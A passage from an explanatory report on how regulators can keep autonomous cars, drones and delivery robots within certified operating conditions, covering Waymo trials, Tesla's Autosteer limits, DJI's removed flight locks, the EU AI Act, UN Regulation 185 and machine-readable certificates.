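The condition for lifting the ban has no published number either, but the formula for failure-free trials could provide one. If cars with the new software encountered 299 closures without entering any, the DMV could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than 1% of similar ones. The closures would have to differ in lighting, traffic and layout, and Waymo would need a separate set of trials for traffic breaks, where there may be no cones.

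California can also respond to breaches that don't justify a ban. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue "notices of noncompliance" to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can electronically declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and stay out of until the incident is over, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

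### Locks that manufacturers left out or removed

Waymo owns its fleet, so it could take every car off the freeways with one decision. A manufacturer that sells its machines has less control over where people use them, unless it builds in a technical lock.

#### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla designed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of its Autopilot system, for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic. For years, drivers could also turn it on elsewhere. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

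In 2019 another driver died in Florida in a crash with a lorry crossing the road, again with Autopilot on. Tesla told the NTSB that limits of this kind did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. This argument has some force, since the driver must watch the road and can take over at any moment. But it relies on drivers knowing and respecting the system's limits, and both crashes are evidence that some don't.

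In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update. The update made warnings to drivers more prominent, suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, and added attention checks, particularly away from controlled-access highways. It did not block Autosteer on other roads. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes involving updated cars and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse part of it.

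Liability has since had an effect too. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot ran through a junction and killed a pedestrian, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The verdict came six years after the death and eight years after the NTSB recommended limiting where the system would work. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, although it still sells a more capable driver-assistance system.

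#### DJI's flight locks

The Chinese drone maker DJI used to block its drones from flying in certain restricted areas, such as around major airports, unless the user had first unlocked the area. In January 2025, DJI replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

DJI pointed out that the US aviation regulator had never required the locks and that the pilot is responsible for flying legally. The locks also caused problems, because DJI's zones did not always match the official ones and a fire service with permission to fly could lose time unlocking its drone. Removing the locks might have little effect on careful pilots, who heed a warning, but it removes the protection against careless ones.

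Fixed locks don't cover temporary hazards. A few days before DJI's announcement, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, where the authorities had closed the airspace because of the fires. A lock prevents such a flight only if the drone has received the new boundary before take-off.

Both companies chose whether to have a lock, and a competitor without one could offer customers more freedom. A regulator that wants technical locks to last therefore has to require them in the certificate. The regulator can still allow an emergency override if the machine records who used it and why.

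### Duties of operators under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, separates the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. This matches the division between the manufacturer and operator of the delivery robot. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 26 requires the deployer to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
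- assign competent people to oversee it
- make sure that any input data under the deployer's control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor it, and suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents
- keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them

If the robot were a high-risk system and its instructions restricted it to covered yards, the operator would breach its duties as a deployer by sending the robot into an open one. The maximum fine for such a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

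The provider's instructions are the weak point, because they have to describe the system's intended purpose and known limits but don't have to use a common set of environment classes. A vague instruction, such as "use in suitable lighting", gives an inspector little to enforce. Cars and aircraft are also largely outside these provisions, because the EU regulates them under separate approval laws.

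The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even on the original timetable, authorities would have had only four months to enforce them by early December 2026, so there is no real record yet of how well they work.

### Reporting under the UN driving regulation

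UN Regulation 185 on driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, puts the main reporting duty on the manufacturer, which must monitor vehicles in use and report safety problems to the approval authority. The underlying treaty gives governments six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December 2026. Nobody has yet reported an incident under it.

Earlier guidelines from the same UN forum distinguish urgent reports, for problems that need a quick remedy, from regular summaries. They list operation outside the ODD as a reportable occurrence. That would give regulators a count of how often machines leave their permitted conditions, even when nobody is hurt, which they lack in most other fields.

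Counts of use outside the certified class will be too low if they rely on the driving system alone. When a Waymo car failed to recognise a construction zone, its software had no basis for recording that the car had entered one. An authority can check the reports against records from other sources, for example by comparing a sample of vehicle positions with the road agency's list of lane closures or with police reports. In a private yard, a rain gauge and a camera at the gate might provide such records.

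### Machine-readable certificates

A certificate on paper depends on somebody reading it. One proposal is to issue certificates that the machine itself can check before it starts. For the delivery robot, the check might work like this:

1. The certifier issues a file with the controller's version, the permitted class, the limits on light and crowds, and an expiry date. It adds a digital signature, a code that reveals any later change to the file.
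2. The site assessor signs a second file with a map of the yard and the class of each part.
3. Before each trip, a simple hand-written program checks both signatures, the dates and the software version.
4. It compares the route with the map and refuses the trip if any part is outside the certified class.
5. Once a day, it downloads a list of withdrawn certificates. If it can't get the list for three days, it stops accepting new trips.
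6. It records every check and refusal for the inspector.

Parts of this already exist. EU rules require national authorities to publish drone zones in a common digital format, and many new drones must be able to load them and warn the pilot, though the drones don't have to stop automatically. The US Department of Transportation supports a common format for agencies to publish the location and times of roadworks.

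Machine-readable certificates would be most useful against mistakes and casual misuse. A robot would not run if a worker borrowed it for an open yard, and it would not start after an uncertified update. The certifier could also withdraw one class from every robot within three days without finding the owners. Three days is a compromise, because a shorter period would stop robots more often when a network fails, while a longer one would let them keep working longer on a withdrawn certificate.

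The signature proves only who signed the file, so if the assessor recorded an open yard as covered, the robot will still pass every check and start its trip. The scheme could even make such errors harder to notice if staff assume that any robot that starts is in the right place.

Temporary conditions are harder still. If a list of lane closures takes five minutes to reach the cars, a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 8.7 kilometres in that time, so the road agency has to publish each closure well before the crew puts out the first cone. The agency can do that for planned works like those in Phoenix, but not for a traffic break that officers start when they see debris on the road, so the car still has to recognise their vehicles for itself.

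### Operating areas set by law

Legislators can also restrict a robot to a particular domain directly. In 2017, Virginia became the first US state to allow delivery robots on sidewalks and crosswalks statewide. It limited their speed to 10 miles an hour and their weight to 50 pounds without cargo. A police officer can check such limits without knowing anything about neural networks, and the limits reduce the harm a collision can do. But they are the same for every controller, so a robot that can't cope with rain may use the same sidewalk as one that can.

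Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is closer to a system of class certificates. A federal agency approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the specific area where it will operate. The second approval lets someone other than the manufacturer and the operator reject an unsuitable area. The operator also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely.

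Approving thousands of yards one by one would be slow, and an approved area can still contain a closed lane or a flooded underpass. A regulator could combine the two approaches. The law would require a certificate, a site assessment and a technical lock, and would make disabling the lock an offence. The details of each class would stay in technical standards, which certifiers can revise much faster than a parliament can amend a law.
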